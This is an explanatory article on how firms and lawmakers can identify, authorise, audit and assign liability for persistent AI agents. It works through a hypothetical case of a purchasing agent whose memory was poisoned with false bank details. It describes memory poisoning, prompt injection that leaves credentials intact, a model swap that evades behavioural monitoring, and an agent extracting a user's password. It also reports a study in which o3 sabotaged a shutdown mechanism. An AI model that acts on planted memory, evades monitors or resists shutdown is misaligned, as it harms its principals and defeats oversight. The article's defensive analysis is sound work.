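# Identity, liability, audit and access rules for persistent AI agents

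## What is a persistent AI agent, and what must rules for it do?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools, with limited human supervision. A system that picks a supplier, places the order and pays the invoice is an agent, but a chatbot that drafts a purchase order for a clerk to check and send is not. A persistent agent keeps running, or resumes, over weeks or months and carries memory from one task to the next. Rules for persistent agents, whether a firm's own or a legislature's, must provide ways to identify which agent acted and for whom, limit what it can access, audit what it did, and assign liability for the harm it causes.

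Definitions of an AI agent vary. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent products and counts a system as an agent only if it can do most of a task on its own, break a broad goal into steps (in practice, at least three tool calls without help), change things outside the conversation, and cope with vague instructions. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* summarises a looser definition from US Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a 2026 bill that has not become law. Under that definition, an agent is a program that uses an AI model to plan, act and use tools to complete a task, whereas a chatbot just answers a single prompt. But the bill concerns consumer-facing agents, so software that buys stock for a wholesale firm would probably fall outside it.

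Estimates of how many firms run AI agents depend heavily on who is surveyed. In the consulting firm McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 40 percent of respondents from organisations with over $1 billion in annual revenue said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier, while the share at smaller organisations stayed at 22 percent (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, *The state of AI in 2026*, 2026). Official figures are lower, even for AI of any kind. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) reports that 19.2 percent of businesses, and 7.9 percent of those in wholesale trade, had used AI over the preceding year. Neither survey separates agents that keep a memory for months from agents that start fresh each time.

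### The parts of an agent

An AI agent is built around a model, a trained program that turns text into more text, including requests to use a tool. The builder adds instructions, which set the agent's role and limits; tools, which let it write to a database, send an email or make a payment; and a memory store, the files or database where it keeps information between tasks. Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* gives a similar list but counts the ability to plan as a separate item. An account of access must also include credentials, which are the keys, certificates or tokens that a computer system accepts as proof of identity or permission.

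Suppose the task is to reorder packing tape. The agent's software gives the model the task, the instructions and any entries in the memory store that look relevant. The model returns a next step, such as a request for the current stock level. The software uses a credential to run that request against the stock database, then gives the model the result. The model returns another step, and the loop continues until the order has gone out. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the same loop. This arrangement is useful to anyone writing rules because the credentials and the memory store usually sit outside the model, in ordinary computer systems where a firm can inspect, change or withdraw them without altering the model.

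People often call an agent by the name of its model, which causes confusion because thousands of different agents can use the same model. An instance is one of possibly many running copies of a model. The agent product is the configured combination of model, instructions, tools, memory and credentials. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes four things a security team might mean by an agent's identity, each of which leaves some questions unanswered.

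| What the team identifies | What it consists of | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Trained weights and architecture | Which of many deployments acted |
| The configured agent | Instructions, persona, access to tools | Whether someone has altered the instructions or stolen the keys |
| The running process | One execution, on one machine, at one moment | What that process will do next |
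| The delegated authority | A grant from a person or organisation | Whether every later link in the chain stayed within the grant |

With a persistent agent, what the second row describes goes on for months. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) says that an agent "can outlive a chat, inference session, model version, or host". Nine of the 30 products in the index let customers choose among models from several providers, so a firm can swap the model and keep the agent's memory, credentials and name.

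### What persistence adds

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, defines persistent agents by what they carry over, not by whether they run continuously. Under this definition, an agent that wakes once a day and acts on stored information is persistent, but one that runs nonstop and erases everything between requests is not.

The distinction matters for safety checks. If an agent resets, a check only needs to confirm that the current request is clean and that the current tool calls have permission. That is not enough when the agent stores information, for two reasons.

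First, a credential issued for one job keeps working after the job is over, unless someone withdraws it. An agent's permissions can also widen without anyone granting more. Ding and colleagues describe how an agent can come to treat a customer's liking for fast checkout, reinforced over many sessions, as permission to skip the confirmation step on a purchase.

The other is that old information affects new actions. A summary from months ago can outweigh fresh evidence because the memory search ranks it higher. An attacker can plant a false entry during one ordinary exchange, and the agent may act on it long after the attacker has left. Filtering new input does not remove an entry already in memory.

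Ding and colleagues limit their claim to information that an agent both keeps and can do damage with. A supplier's bank details are a plain example. This seems the right response to the reasonable objection that most of what agents remember is disposable, and that elaborate controls would not be worthwhile when a user can overwrite a wrong preference. Researchers have given this part of the problem less attention than the rest. Of the 435 works, 72 dealt with what authorises a stored item to influence an action, and 27 offered a way to roll back a bad one. These are counts of research papers, so they offer little direct evidence of what commercial products can do.

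### One instruction, many acts

An orchestrator is an agent that assigns work to other agents, called subagents. A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The delegation chain is the sequence of grants by which authority passes from a principal to an agent and on to its subagents.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses a story set in 2030 to show how quickly such a chain gets out of control. Someone taps "Yes" when a phone offers to speed up the home internet. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's AI service, and sends out cheap open-source agents to probe the router, which in turn use an outside network-mapping service. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been piggybacking on a defence contractor's. The open-source agents no longer exist. The systems from the named companies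 all report that they stayed within the user's settings, and nobody claims the instance that approved the route.

The numbers in this fictional story are modest. Arbel and colleagues point to Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model on the market when they wrote, which can direct up to 100 subagents. They first want the law to establish what they call thin identity, which ties each act to a responsible human or firm. Thick identity, by contrast, distinguishes one agent from another as an actor with its own goals.

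Copying also multiplies permissions. Otsuka and colleagues say that each handover in a delegation chain must narrow the set of permitted actions. As of April 2026, they had found no deployed standard that would let an outsider verify a chain with several links.

### The parties

The deployer is the organisation that puts an agent into use, called the "operator" in some US bills. A firm that runs an agent for its own purchasing is both deployer and principal. If a travel company runs an agent that books trips for its customers, the company is the deployer and each customer is a principal. The user is whoever gives the agent a particular request, often an employee who is neither principal nor deployer.

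The developer is the company that builds the underlying model or the agent product, and these are often two different companies. Almost all the products in the index rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. An outside vendor may also rent out a subagent or tool that the deployer's agent calls.

Each party in this arrangement has only partial knowledge of the agent. Staufer and colleagues observe that when a business sets up its own agent on a software company's platform, neither side fully controls the joint product. The platform company cannot foresee every use, and the business cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. Developers may also have their own interests. The Regulatory Review gives the example of a shopping agent whose developer uses instructions hidden from the user to make it favour retailers that share revenue. The legal scholar Christina Lee calls such developers "shadow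 principals" because they keep an influence over the agent that does not fit any category in agency law, the law of acting on someone else's behalf.

### Employees, companies and ordinary software

An AI agent is harder to identify and hold liable than an employee. Firms still tend to compare the two, and give an agent a role, an account and a spending limit as they would a new clerk. Colleagues can recognise a clerk from one day to the next, but an agent can run in many places at once. Otsuka and colleagues note that identity systems for people rest on stable features such as fingerprints, while an agent's model, instructions and credentials can all change. An agent also can't be penalised as a clerk can, by losing a job or paying damages, because it owns nothing and no court can order it to pay.

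Deven Desai and Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology argue, according to The Regulatory Review's summary, that the technical systems around an AI agent constrain it in ways that are arguably stronger than the law's constraints on human agents. The argument has some merit, since a firm can read an agent's whole memory store and cut off its credentials in seconds, while an employer cannot read a clerk's memory. But the firm has this advantage only if it has built the controls and someone uses them.

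Companies look closer to agents in some respects, since a company acts through many people and survives the replacement of all of them. But the law gives a company property, a name others can sue it under, and human officers outsiders can identify, and an agent has none of these by default. Arbel and colleagues stress the officers, because without identified people nobody could tell whether someone with authority had caused the company to act.

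An AI agent is software, and much of what security teams know about software applies to it. But agents are less predictable. The same model can give different outputs for the same input, so a credential that proves which program is calling does not establish what that program will do. Booth and colleagues ask how a firm can apply least privilege, the rule that an agent gets only the access its present task needs, when nobody can fully predict the actions the task will require. They also ask a more basic question, how AI agents differ from other software agents. NIST was still collecting answers from the public in spring 2026.

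### Four jobs that depend on each other

Identification comes first because the other jobs depend on it. A payment system can hold an agent to a limit only if it can tell that agent's requests from everyone else's. Many firms cannot do this. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, 21.9 percent of organisations treat agents as separate identities, 45.6 percent run them on shared keys, and the rest use human staff's credentials. If five agents share a key, an auditor who traces a payment to that key cannot tell which of them made it.

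Liability depends on the audit more in some cases than in others. If every agent in a chain belongs to one firm, the victim may not need to know which agent acted, since the firm is the obvious defendant either way. But when the chain crosses company lines, as in the story of the home network, each company can blame the next, and a claim may fail simply because nobody can tell whose agent caused the harm.

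A firm that expects to pay for its agents' mistakes also has a reason to spend money on separate credentials and decent logs, and tight limits on access cap the losses that could later reach a court. The NIST concept paper covers identification, authorisation, delegation, logging and tracking where an agent's data came from. It does not cover who pays for an agent's mistakes, and it excludes agents from untrusted outside sources from the project's first phase.

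### The wholesaler's purchasing agent

In this hypothetical case, a wholesaler's purchasing agent has run for nine months. The agent can spend up to $50,000 per order and directs four subagents, one of which the wholesaler rents from an outside vendor.

In month three the agent processes a document from a supplier that contains false bank details, which go into the memory store. In month six a new model replaces the old one, and the memory carries over. In month nine the agent sends four payments of $45,000, a total loss of $180,000, to the account in its memory, which belongs to a fraudster.

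Each payment was $5,000 under the limit, which applied to single orders, not their total. The model in use in month nine had never processed the supplier's document. A filter on that month's incoming documents would have missed the false details because they had been in the store for half a year.

Is the agent that paid the same agent that read the document, now that it runs on a different model? Could the bank tell that software was giving the order, and on whose authority? Did the supplier have a right to know that it was dealing with an agent? Whose job was it to cap the monthly total, or to require a phone call before any supplier's bank details changed? The wholesaler also needs to know what else from that document is still in memory, whether its logs record what the rented subagent contributed, and how to stop the agent without leaving four subagents running with working credentials.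 Who bears the $180,000 loss: the wholesaler, the company that built the agent, the company that built the model, the vendor, or the supplier whose document contained the false details?

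## When is it still the same agent?

Whether the wholesaler's agent was still the same after its model changed depends on what makes an agent the same over time, and there is no agreement on that. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) raises but does not answer the questions of whether an agent survives the transfer of its memory to a new substrate and which of two copies is the original.

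Even counting agents is hard. A firm can copy an agent, split its work among the copies, combine two agents into one, move an agent to another model, or delete it. Agents can't be counted by their hardware, as Arbel and colleagues point out, because a single conversation with a model can move between chips in several data centres. An operator can copy only the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), copy the instructions too, or include the agent's whole history so far. Nobody can reliably read an agent's aims from its weights, so observers have to infer them from behaviour, and two agents may behave alike while pursuing different goals.

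Philosophers have several candidates for what persists, including the abstract model, a single execution of it, a conversation, and the larger software around them. *This Is So Claude!* (2026), a philosophy paper, describes the usual method as setting conditions for sameness and then checking which candidate still meets them after a hardware move, an interruption or a change to the model. It questions whether strict identity must be settled first when the subject is how people recognise a familiar AI character. A firm can be flexible too, using one criterion to decide who pays and another to decide which agent to switch off.

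### Is it enough to find the responsible human?

Thin identity ties each act to a human or firm, much as "know your customer" rules make banks establish who is behind an account. It is hard to achieve. Arbel and colleagues note that anyone who runs agents risks liability and so has a reason to keep the agents' acts hard to trace, and that starting a new instance is far easier than stealing a person's identity or setting up a shell company.

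Many legal scholars think thin identity is all the law needs. Arbel and colleagues quote Jack Balkin, who wrote in 2015 that the key question is "how to allocate rights and duties among human beings" when robots and AI systems cause benefits or injuries. He reasoned that the law does not treat these systems as having rights or responsibilities. Maarten Herbosch argued in 2025 that the case for treating agents as legal persons was weak because they were still so limited and needed so much human consultation. Arbel and colleagues reply that this already feels dated.

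Arbel and colleagues argue for thick identity, which distinguishes agents as actors with their own goals, partly because the human principal may be abroad, dead or unable to pay. Their main argument is that the principal may lack the information needed to prevent harm. Suppose a Walmart employee goes on a murderous rampage and the law can punish only Walmart. The company may have had no way to foresee the crime, while the employee could have chosen not to commit it. Arbel and colleagues think AI agents put their principals in the same position. An agent's goals come from a mixture of training, instructions, user requests and stored memories that no human fully controls, and it makes many decisions that no human reviews. A principal who took reasonable care could still have failed to prevent the harm, so they want the law to be able to penalise the agent as well.

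A penalty deters only if it falls on the right agent. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't change what Betty does. If each twin is content as long as either of them gets what she wants, deterrence requires punishing both. Counting AI agents for legal purposes therefore requires knowing which systems share goals.

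The argument about information is good, but it supports thick identity only if agents have something to lose and respond to the threat of losing it. Agents own nothing today, so Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company for AI systems to run. Their evidence that agents would respond includes an online simulation in which models adjust to changing legal penalties. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risk, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when warned in the prompt that the machine held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models care about their copies, but the models may just have been reacting to the prompt's wording.

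Balkin's approach gives a court enough to start with on the wholesaler's $180,000, since the wholesaler, the vendor and the developers are all firms that a court can name. The approach does not help the wholesaler's security team, who have to decide which agent to stop and which memory to clean. They need a unit that is smaller than the principal and easier to check than an agent's goals.

### Six criteria and four events

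Whether an agent is still the same could depend on its model weights, instance, memory, credential, goals or principal. These criteria lead to different conclusions when a new model replaces the old one, when an operator copies the agent, including its memory, and runs both, when someone combines two agents' memories into a single store, or when the agent passes to a new owner.

| Criterion | New model | Copy | Merged memories | New owner |
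|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | New agent | Still one agent | No change | Same agent |
| Instance | Partly new | Two agents | New agent | Same agent |
| Memory | Same agent | Two equal claimants | Heir to both | Same agent, if the memory goes too |
| Credential | Same agent | One agent, if both use the same key | Depends on which keys survive | Same agent until someone changes the key |
| Goals | Hard to tell | One or two | Hard to tell | Probably a new agent |
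| Principal | Same agent | Still one agent | One agent, if both had the same principal | New agent |

If agents are identified by their model weights, thousands of unrelated agents count as one, and a single agent becomes a new one at every upgrade. Some designers want an upgraded agent to count as new. Otsuka and colleagues describe a scheme that includes a digital fingerprint of the model in the agent's identity record, so that any change to the model invalidates the identity. That would suit a regulator who had approved one exact version. In the wholesaler's case, it would break the agent's record in month six, at the point where an investigator needs to trace the false bank details from one model to the next.

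Memory is a better test of whether an agent is still the same after an upgrade. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) defines a persistent agent as an identity record, a memory and a "body" of code, prompts, tools and policies, and treats the model, server and chat channel as replaceable. Zhao and Zhao moved a working agent to another host, switched it from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude, and changed its chat service. Its identity, memory and task numbers survived each change. They note that this does not show the agent behaved the same way afterwards.

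Copying is the weak point of any definition based on memory. If an operator copies the agent's files to two servers, both copies have the same name and past. Zhao and Zhao therefore add a rule about authority. Before a move, the system stops taking new work and advances a counter, then rejects requests with the old number, so that only one copy can continue as the agent. The rule works only if the software cooperates. A stolen copy with working credentials can keep operating unless the outside services it uses also cut it off. Zhao and Zhao list restarting, moving, copying and forking among the things that can happen to an agent, but not merging.

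Credentials are easy to check, but they give little information about the agent that holds them. Several agents that share a key look like one agent, and a single agent looks like two if its owner replaces the key without linking the records. Otsuka and colleagues warn that someone could run a single agent identity across hundreds of instances at once, all with the same credential. An attacker can also take over an agent by planting instructions in the text it reads. This leaves the agent's credentials intact, so it still passes every credential check.

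Arbel and colleagues most want to track agents' goals, which are also the hardest to observe. Even a complete list of goals might not settle how many agents there are. If an agent and its copy both want an order placed, either can achieve the goal for both, but they may be rivals if each wants to place the order itself. Behavioural tests are a possible substitute for tracking goals. *Identity Is More Than Recall* offers one that checks whether an agent keeps to a declared set of properties and commitments, but cautions that a pass does not prove that two runs belong to the same security principal, meaning the party whose permissions a computer system recognises.

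Identifying agents by their principal is right for billing but too coarse for most other purposes. All of a firm's agents count as one, so the criterion cannot help anyone decide which of them to stop. When the firm is sold, the buyer gets what counts as a new agent, even though the software is unchanged and any false entries are still in its memory.

### Two proposals for agent IDs

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes attaching IDs to instances. An instance, in the paper's usage, is a user together with a history of interaction, roughly one chat session. The paper proposes IDs at this level because two instances of the same system can behave differently, whether because of what their users told them, because an attacker hijacked one, or because one malfunctioned. It compares the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which people can use to look up the maintenance history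 of one Boeing 747 as well as facts about all 747s.

The ID has one part for the system and one for the instance, and it can link to further information such as past incidents. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest that an instance keep its ID if a user saves it and reloads it later. If an instance branches into two, each branch gets a new ID linked to its ancestor. An instance formed from several others also gets a new ID, linked to all of them.

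This handles copies and mergers well. A merged agent that inherits a false entry would carry a link back to the agent that first stored it. Upgrades are less clear. Chan and colleagues say the system part of the identifier should change when the underlying model does, while their rule on reloading suggests the instance part should stay the same. They don't discuss reloading an old instance onto a new model. A sale is a bigger problem because they define an instance by its *initial* user, so the ID could remain in use after the sale without showing that someone else was now responsible.

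Users can also avoid the links easily. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a user could paste an old instance's inputs into a new one, and that they have not worked out how IDs would apply to agents that people run on their own machines. They recommend only limited experiments, mainly where an agent can move money or contact people.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) combines four criteria in its ABCD framework. A is for algorithm, a fingerprint of the model and its configuration. B is for behaviour, measured over a set period by indicators such as response time and refusal rate. C is for cryptographic identity, a unique identifier tied to a private key. D is for delegation, a record of who owns the agent, what it may do and until when. Ramil and colleagues accept that many agents may share a model fingerprint, and rely on cryptographic identity to tell them apart.

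An announced upgrade causes little difficulty under this framework, since the identifier stays the same and the owner registers the new model. A secret swap is harder to catch. The model's weights stay private after deployment, so outsiders can't check the fingerprint directly and have to watch for changes in behaviour. In an example from Ramil and colleagues, a trading agent normally responds in 200 milliseconds and the system tolerates a deviation of 45 milliseconds, so a response time of 280 milliseconds raises an alarm but 230 does not. Someone who swaps the model can escape detection by keeping every monitored measure within its tolerance.

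The framework also covers the sale of an agent. An action goes through only if the person who authorised it is the registered owner and the permission has neither expired nor been revoked, so the seller's permissions stop working once the ownership record changes. A copy with its own key is a separate agent, but a copy with the original's private key is indistinguishable from the original. The proof that nobody can impersonate a registered agent assumes that the impostor doesn't have that key.

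ABCD fails on mergers because none of its four layers records what is in the agent's memory. Two agents could pool their memories without changing the model, the keys or the owner. The same gap would have mattered to the wholesaler in month three. The false bank details would not have changed anything the framework records until the agent acted on them, and perhaps not even then, since each payment was within the agent's limit.

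So neither proposal handles all four events, though their weaknesses mostly differ. A firm could combine the ancestor links from Chan and colleagues with the separate ownership record from Ramil and colleagues, and add a version history for the memory store, as Zhao and Zhao's design does.

### How many agents does the wholesaler have?

The answer depends on the setup. Suppose the orchestrator and the three in-house subagents run on the same model, switched to the new one together in month six, and share one memory store and one key. The rented subagent runs on its vendor's model and has its own memory and key.

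| Criterion | Number of agents |
|---|---|
| Model weights | Three over the nine months: the old model, the new one and the vendor's |
| Instance | Five at any one time; nine in all if the upgrade gave the four in-house agents new IDs |
| Memory | Two |
| Credential | Two, or five if each agent had its own key |
| Goals | Anywhere from one to five |
| Principal | One if the rented subagent acts only for the wholesaler, two if it also serves the vendor |

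The agent that paid the fraudster was the same agent that read the document if judged by memory, credential and principal, but a different one if judged by model weights. Treating it as the same agent is more useful to an investigator, because that leads back to month three and the supplier's document. The upgrade still matters, because any tests the wholesaler ran before month six were of a different model.

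### Which changes should need fresh approval?

An agent can remain the same agent and still need a new safety check. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, measured what happens when one model uses memory that another model stored. They wrote 48 artificial histories with 160 questions on each, had two small open-weight models turn the histories into stored memories, and had each model answer questions from the other's store.

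The result depended on the memory's format. Accuracy hardly changed when the memory was a set of facts in a fixed structure, but when it consisted of notes that the first model had written in its own words, accuracy shifted by +9.91 percentage points in one direction of the swap and by −13.28 in the other. Such a system reports no error, because the agent still starts and the database still returns results. Updating only part of the search index raised accuracy by about 5 points, compared with about 12 for a full update. The models were small and the histories artificial, so the exact figures may not carry over to a commercial agent, but they are reason enough to test an upgrade on the agent's existing memory.

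A firm could adopt a simple rule without waiting for a legislature. An agent needs fresh approval after any change that could alter what it does, what it can reach, or who answers for it. Changes that affect none of these only need a log entry. The approval should come from the agent's sponsor, the named employee who answers for it inside the firm. In practice:

- A new model, or a new version of the old one, needs approval after tests on the existing memory. So do new instructions, new tools, a new memory search system and a higher spending limit.
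- A copy needs its own ID, its own credential and its own approval before it acts. Otherwise two copies can each spend up to the limit that the firm meant for one.
- Merging, importing or restoring a memory store needs approval, with a record of where each part came from.
- When the owner changes, all permissions lapse until the new owner grants them again. A new sponsor should review the agent before taking it on.
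- Restarting the agent, replacing its key or moving it to an equivalent server needs only a log entry. If the new server gives it access to more systems, the move needs approval.

One difficulty is that a firm may not know that a model has changed. Chan and colleagues noted in April 2024 that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described the system. The wholesaler would need a contract that requires its vendor to give notice before changing the rented subagent's model, and would need to monitor the subagent's behaviour in case the vendor doesn't.

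An agent's memory grows a little every day, and no single addition is large enough to trigger a review, so approvals should expire. Ramil and colleagues give their trading agent permission for 30 days at a time, and a purchasing agent's approval might reasonably last three months.

Under this rule the wholesaler would have reviewed its agent in month six, three months before the payments. Whether the review would have prevented the loss depends on what it tested. Goyal and Ray's method checks whether a new model can accurately retrieve stored data, and an agent that did this perfectly would have retrieved the fraudster's account number. To catch the false number, someone would have had to compare the stored bank details with a source outside the agent's memory, such as the supplier's signed contract, or call the supplier on a number the firm already had.

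## How does an agent prove who it is and whom it acts for?

An approval is of little use if the payment system can't verify that a request comes from the agent the sponsor approved. Authentication checks that a request comes from the agent named in it, and authorisation then determines what that agent may do. An agent may also have to prove whom it acts for, since the same purchasing agent might place one order for the warehouse manager and the next on a schedule, with no person involved.

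The number of accounts makes this hard to manage informally. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in company systems, which found 144 of them for every human identity. Non-human identities include ordinary software as well as AI agents.

### Keys, names and accounts

Programs often authenticate each other with public-key signatures. The agent's software holds a private key, which is a long secret number, and the firm gives the matching public key to any system that needs it. When the agent connects to the stock database, the database sends a new random number. The agent's software signs that number with the private key, and the database checks the signature with the public key. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one, so a correct signature shows that whoever answered had the private key. An eavesdropper who records the exchange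 can't reuse the signature, because the database sends a different number each time.

The agent's software still has to get a credential that other systems trust. Many firms paste a secret into a settings file, where anyone who can read the file can copy it. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a standard that avoids this for running software. An identity service checks details of the program requesting a credential, such as which file it started from and which account it runs under. If these details match an entry that an administrator registered earlier, the service issues a short-lived certificate with the program's name. The program gets a new certificate before the old one expires.

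OpenID Connect is mainly for identifying people. When an employee signs in, the firm's identity provider (the central system that checks passwords) issues a signed statement of who signed in, which application the statement is for and when it expires. The application checks the signature and never sees the password. An agent's software can use the same kind of statement to identify the employee behind a request. OpenID Connect extends OAuth 2.0, a standard for granting limited permissions.

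SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management) manages accounts. If the wholesaler's agent has accounts in the stock system, the email system and the accounting software, SCIM lets a central directory create, update or remove all three using a common format. Booth and colleagues note that SCIM does not authenticate or authorise anything. It is most useful when an agent is retired, because someone could use a forgotten account to get into that system.

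No single standard covers an agent's full lifecycle. Otsuka and colleagues reviewed ten standards, regulations and guidelines in April 2026 and rated only SPIFFE, together with the related standard WIMSE, as ready for production use. They judged SAML, an older standard for signing in to business software, unsuitable for agents because it is designed for a human using a browser.

### From enrolment to retirement

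An agent's identity begins with enrolment in an inventory of every agent the firm runs. The main difficulty is agents that nobody enrols. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) says that most organisations already have unapproved AI agents in use, often without their directors' knowledge. A firm can reduce the problem by issuing credentials only to agents in the inventory, but an employee could still lend an agent a personal login.

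The firm should name a sponsor when it enrols the agent, before the agent has any access. The table shows a record that the wholesaler might have had for its purchasing agent in month seven. The identifier, display name, sponsor and kind correspond to fields in the agent directory that Microsoft sells. The model, memory and approval entries are additions that would help the wholesaler notice when the agent needs a new review.

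| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | PA-0417 (permanent, never reused) |
| Display name | Purchasing agent |
| Kind | Purchasing orchestrator, with the name of the company that built it |
| Principal | The wholesaler |
| Sponsor | Ruth Amadi, purchasing manager |
| Technical owner | Piet Lammers, IT department |
| Model | Name and exact version, in use since month six |
| Memory store | Location, and the version checked at the last review |
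| Public key | Fingerprint of the current key, with its expiry date |
| Permissions | Link to the access policy, including the $50,000 limit per order |
| Subagents | Identifiers of three in-house subagents and one rented from a vendor |
| Approval | Given in month six, for three months |
| Status | Active |

The record contains only the public key. Ideally, the agent's software generates both keys on the machine where it will run and sends the public key to the directory, so nobody has to copy or email the private key. Each of the three in-house subagents needs its own record and key.

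From then on, the accounting software authenticates the agent at every request. It checks the signature, looks up PA-0417, and confirms that the record is active and the key is current before checking whether the agent may make this payment. If it authenticated the agent only at startup, an agent that runs for months could keep working after the firm withdrew its credential, until the next restart. S2i2's *When Software Starts Acting on Its Own*, a summary of multinational government guidance on agent security, lists continuous identity verification among the recommendations, with fresh cryptographic proof before any call that uses special privileges.

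Keys should expire quickly, so software has to renew them without human help. But an agent that everyone has forgotten can then go on renewing its key for years. A sensible fix is to make renewal depend on the approval date in the record. If the sponsor hasn't renewed the approval, the directory stops issuing keys and the agent loses access within hours or days.

If Amadi leaves the company, the directory should alert her manager before her account closes, so that a successor has time to review the agent. If nobody agrees to become the agent's sponsor within a set time, perhaps two weeks, the firm should suspend it, because there is nobody to notice when its work stops making sense.

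To retire the agent, the firm revokes its key, removes its accounts from every connected system, and retires or reassigns its subagents. It should keep the agent's record. A supplier might dispute an invoice a year later, and the identifier on the payment would be useless if the firm had deleted the record or given the identifier to another agent.

### Borrowed logins

The quickest way to get an agent working is to give it an employee's password, or run it on the employee's computer under the employee's account. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, reports that handing over credentials like this has quickly become common. The systems the agent uses then cannot distinguish it from the employee.

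If the wholesaler's agent had used Amadi's login, the accounting software would have recorded four payments by Amadi, and she would have found it hard to prove that she didn't make them. She could also have stolen the money herself and blamed the agent. The firm could not have blocked the agent without locking her out too, and the agent could have opened everything she could, including files unrelated to purchasing.

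NIST recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates it. In Microsoft's system, when an agent acts for an employee who has signed in, the access token (a signed, temporary pass) lists the employee as the subject and the agent as the actor. An investigator can then see that a purchasing agent made a payment on the employee's behalf, and the firm can suspend the agent while the employee keeps working.

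A token that names Amadi shows that the agent had access on her behalf, but not that she knew about a particular payment. An agent that reorders stock overnight may have no user, in which case Microsoft's token names only the agent as the subject. Someone investigating the payments would then have to look up the agent's sponsor in the directory.

Asking a person to approve each step may not solve this. NIST warns of consent fatigue, in which people who see too many requests start to click "allow" without reading them. Attackers already exploit this habit by flooding employees with login prompts until one gives in. If Amadi approved the payment by reflex, her name would be on it even though she hadn't really decided to make it.

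An agent with its own identity can still end up using someone else's. Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, includes a way to ask the user for more information during a task. NIST points out that an agent could use this to obtain the user's password. The protocol's documentation warns against using the feature for sensitive information, but a firm would be wise to block such requests in software.

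### Microsoft's directory of agents

Businesses use Microsoft Entra to manage employees' accounts, and Entra Agent ID extends it to AI agents. Every agent identity comes from a blueprint, a template for one kind of agent. Microsoft's example is a "Sales Assistant Agent" that separate teams use for North America, South America and other markets. Each team's agent has its own identity, but an administrator can disable all of them or withdraw a permission from all of them in one step.

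The agent identities have no keys or passwords of their own. The blueprint holds the certificate or secret and uses it to obtain tokens for each agent. This makes it practical for a firm to follow Microsoft's advice to give every agent instance a separate identity, because the firm has far fewer secrets to protect and renew. But Microsoft describes the blueprint as authorised to impersonate the agents it creates, so a thief with the blueprint's credential could probably obtain tokens in the name of any of them. The logs would then record the thief's actions under several agents' names.

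Microsoft requires at least one sponsor for every agent identity and every blueprint. A separate technical owner is optional. Microsoft's *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints* makes the sponsor accountable for the agent's purpose, lifecycle decisions and access reviews, while the owner handles configuration and operations. This division makes sense for the wholesaler, where Amadi would know whether the agent should be paying a particular supplier but might not know how to replace a certificate.

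The sponsor can be an individual or a group. A group avoids a gap when one person leaves, but a large group may have no member who feels responsible. A firm could send alerts to the group and still name one member who has to answer. EntraDiff, a log of changes to Microsoft's documentation, lists policies that require someone to reconfirm an agent periodically, set a minimum number of sponsors and deal with inactive agents.

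A vendor can publish a blueprint for its customers to add to their own directories. If the wholesaler added one for the rented subagent, the subagent would have a local identity that the wholesaler could inspect and disable. But the vendor would keep some control. EntraDiff records a warning that globally disabling a blueprint can make related agents at other organisations fail, so a vendor's emergency shutdown might interrupt the wholesaler's purchasing without notice.

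A firm can set the directory to let any user create a blueprint, which makes enrolment easier but may fill the inventory with agents that nobody has reviewed. Microsoft also says that one of its main activity logs does not separate agents from other identities. Requests from agent identities appear as applications, and if an agent has the optional second account for systems that accept only users, its requests appear as a user's. An investigator has to match the log entries against sign-in records to find out which came from agents.

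### NIST's project

Microsoft's directory is one company's design, and Otsuka and colleagues found that competing products use incompatible credential formats and delegation rules. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence hopes to show how firms can use common standards for agent identity. Its concept paper, by Booth and colleagues, was open for comment from February 5 to April 2, 2026.

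The paper consists mostly of questions. Booth and colleagues ask what information is essential to an agent's identity, whether that identity should last or end with the task, and whether a firm should tie it to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. They ask what counts as strong authentication for an agent, and how firms should issue, update and revoke its keys. They also ask how to connect an agent to the human who authorised an action, and how to limit the damage from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads.

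The project covers agents inside enterprises, where the firm has more control over both the agents and the systems they use. The suggested examples are agents that help office staff, analyse security information, or develop and deploy software. None of these pays suppliers, but the wholesaler's four in-house agents would still fit the scope. The rented subagent is a borderline case because it runs on a vendor's systems under a contract, which makes it neither fully internal nor an unknown outsider.

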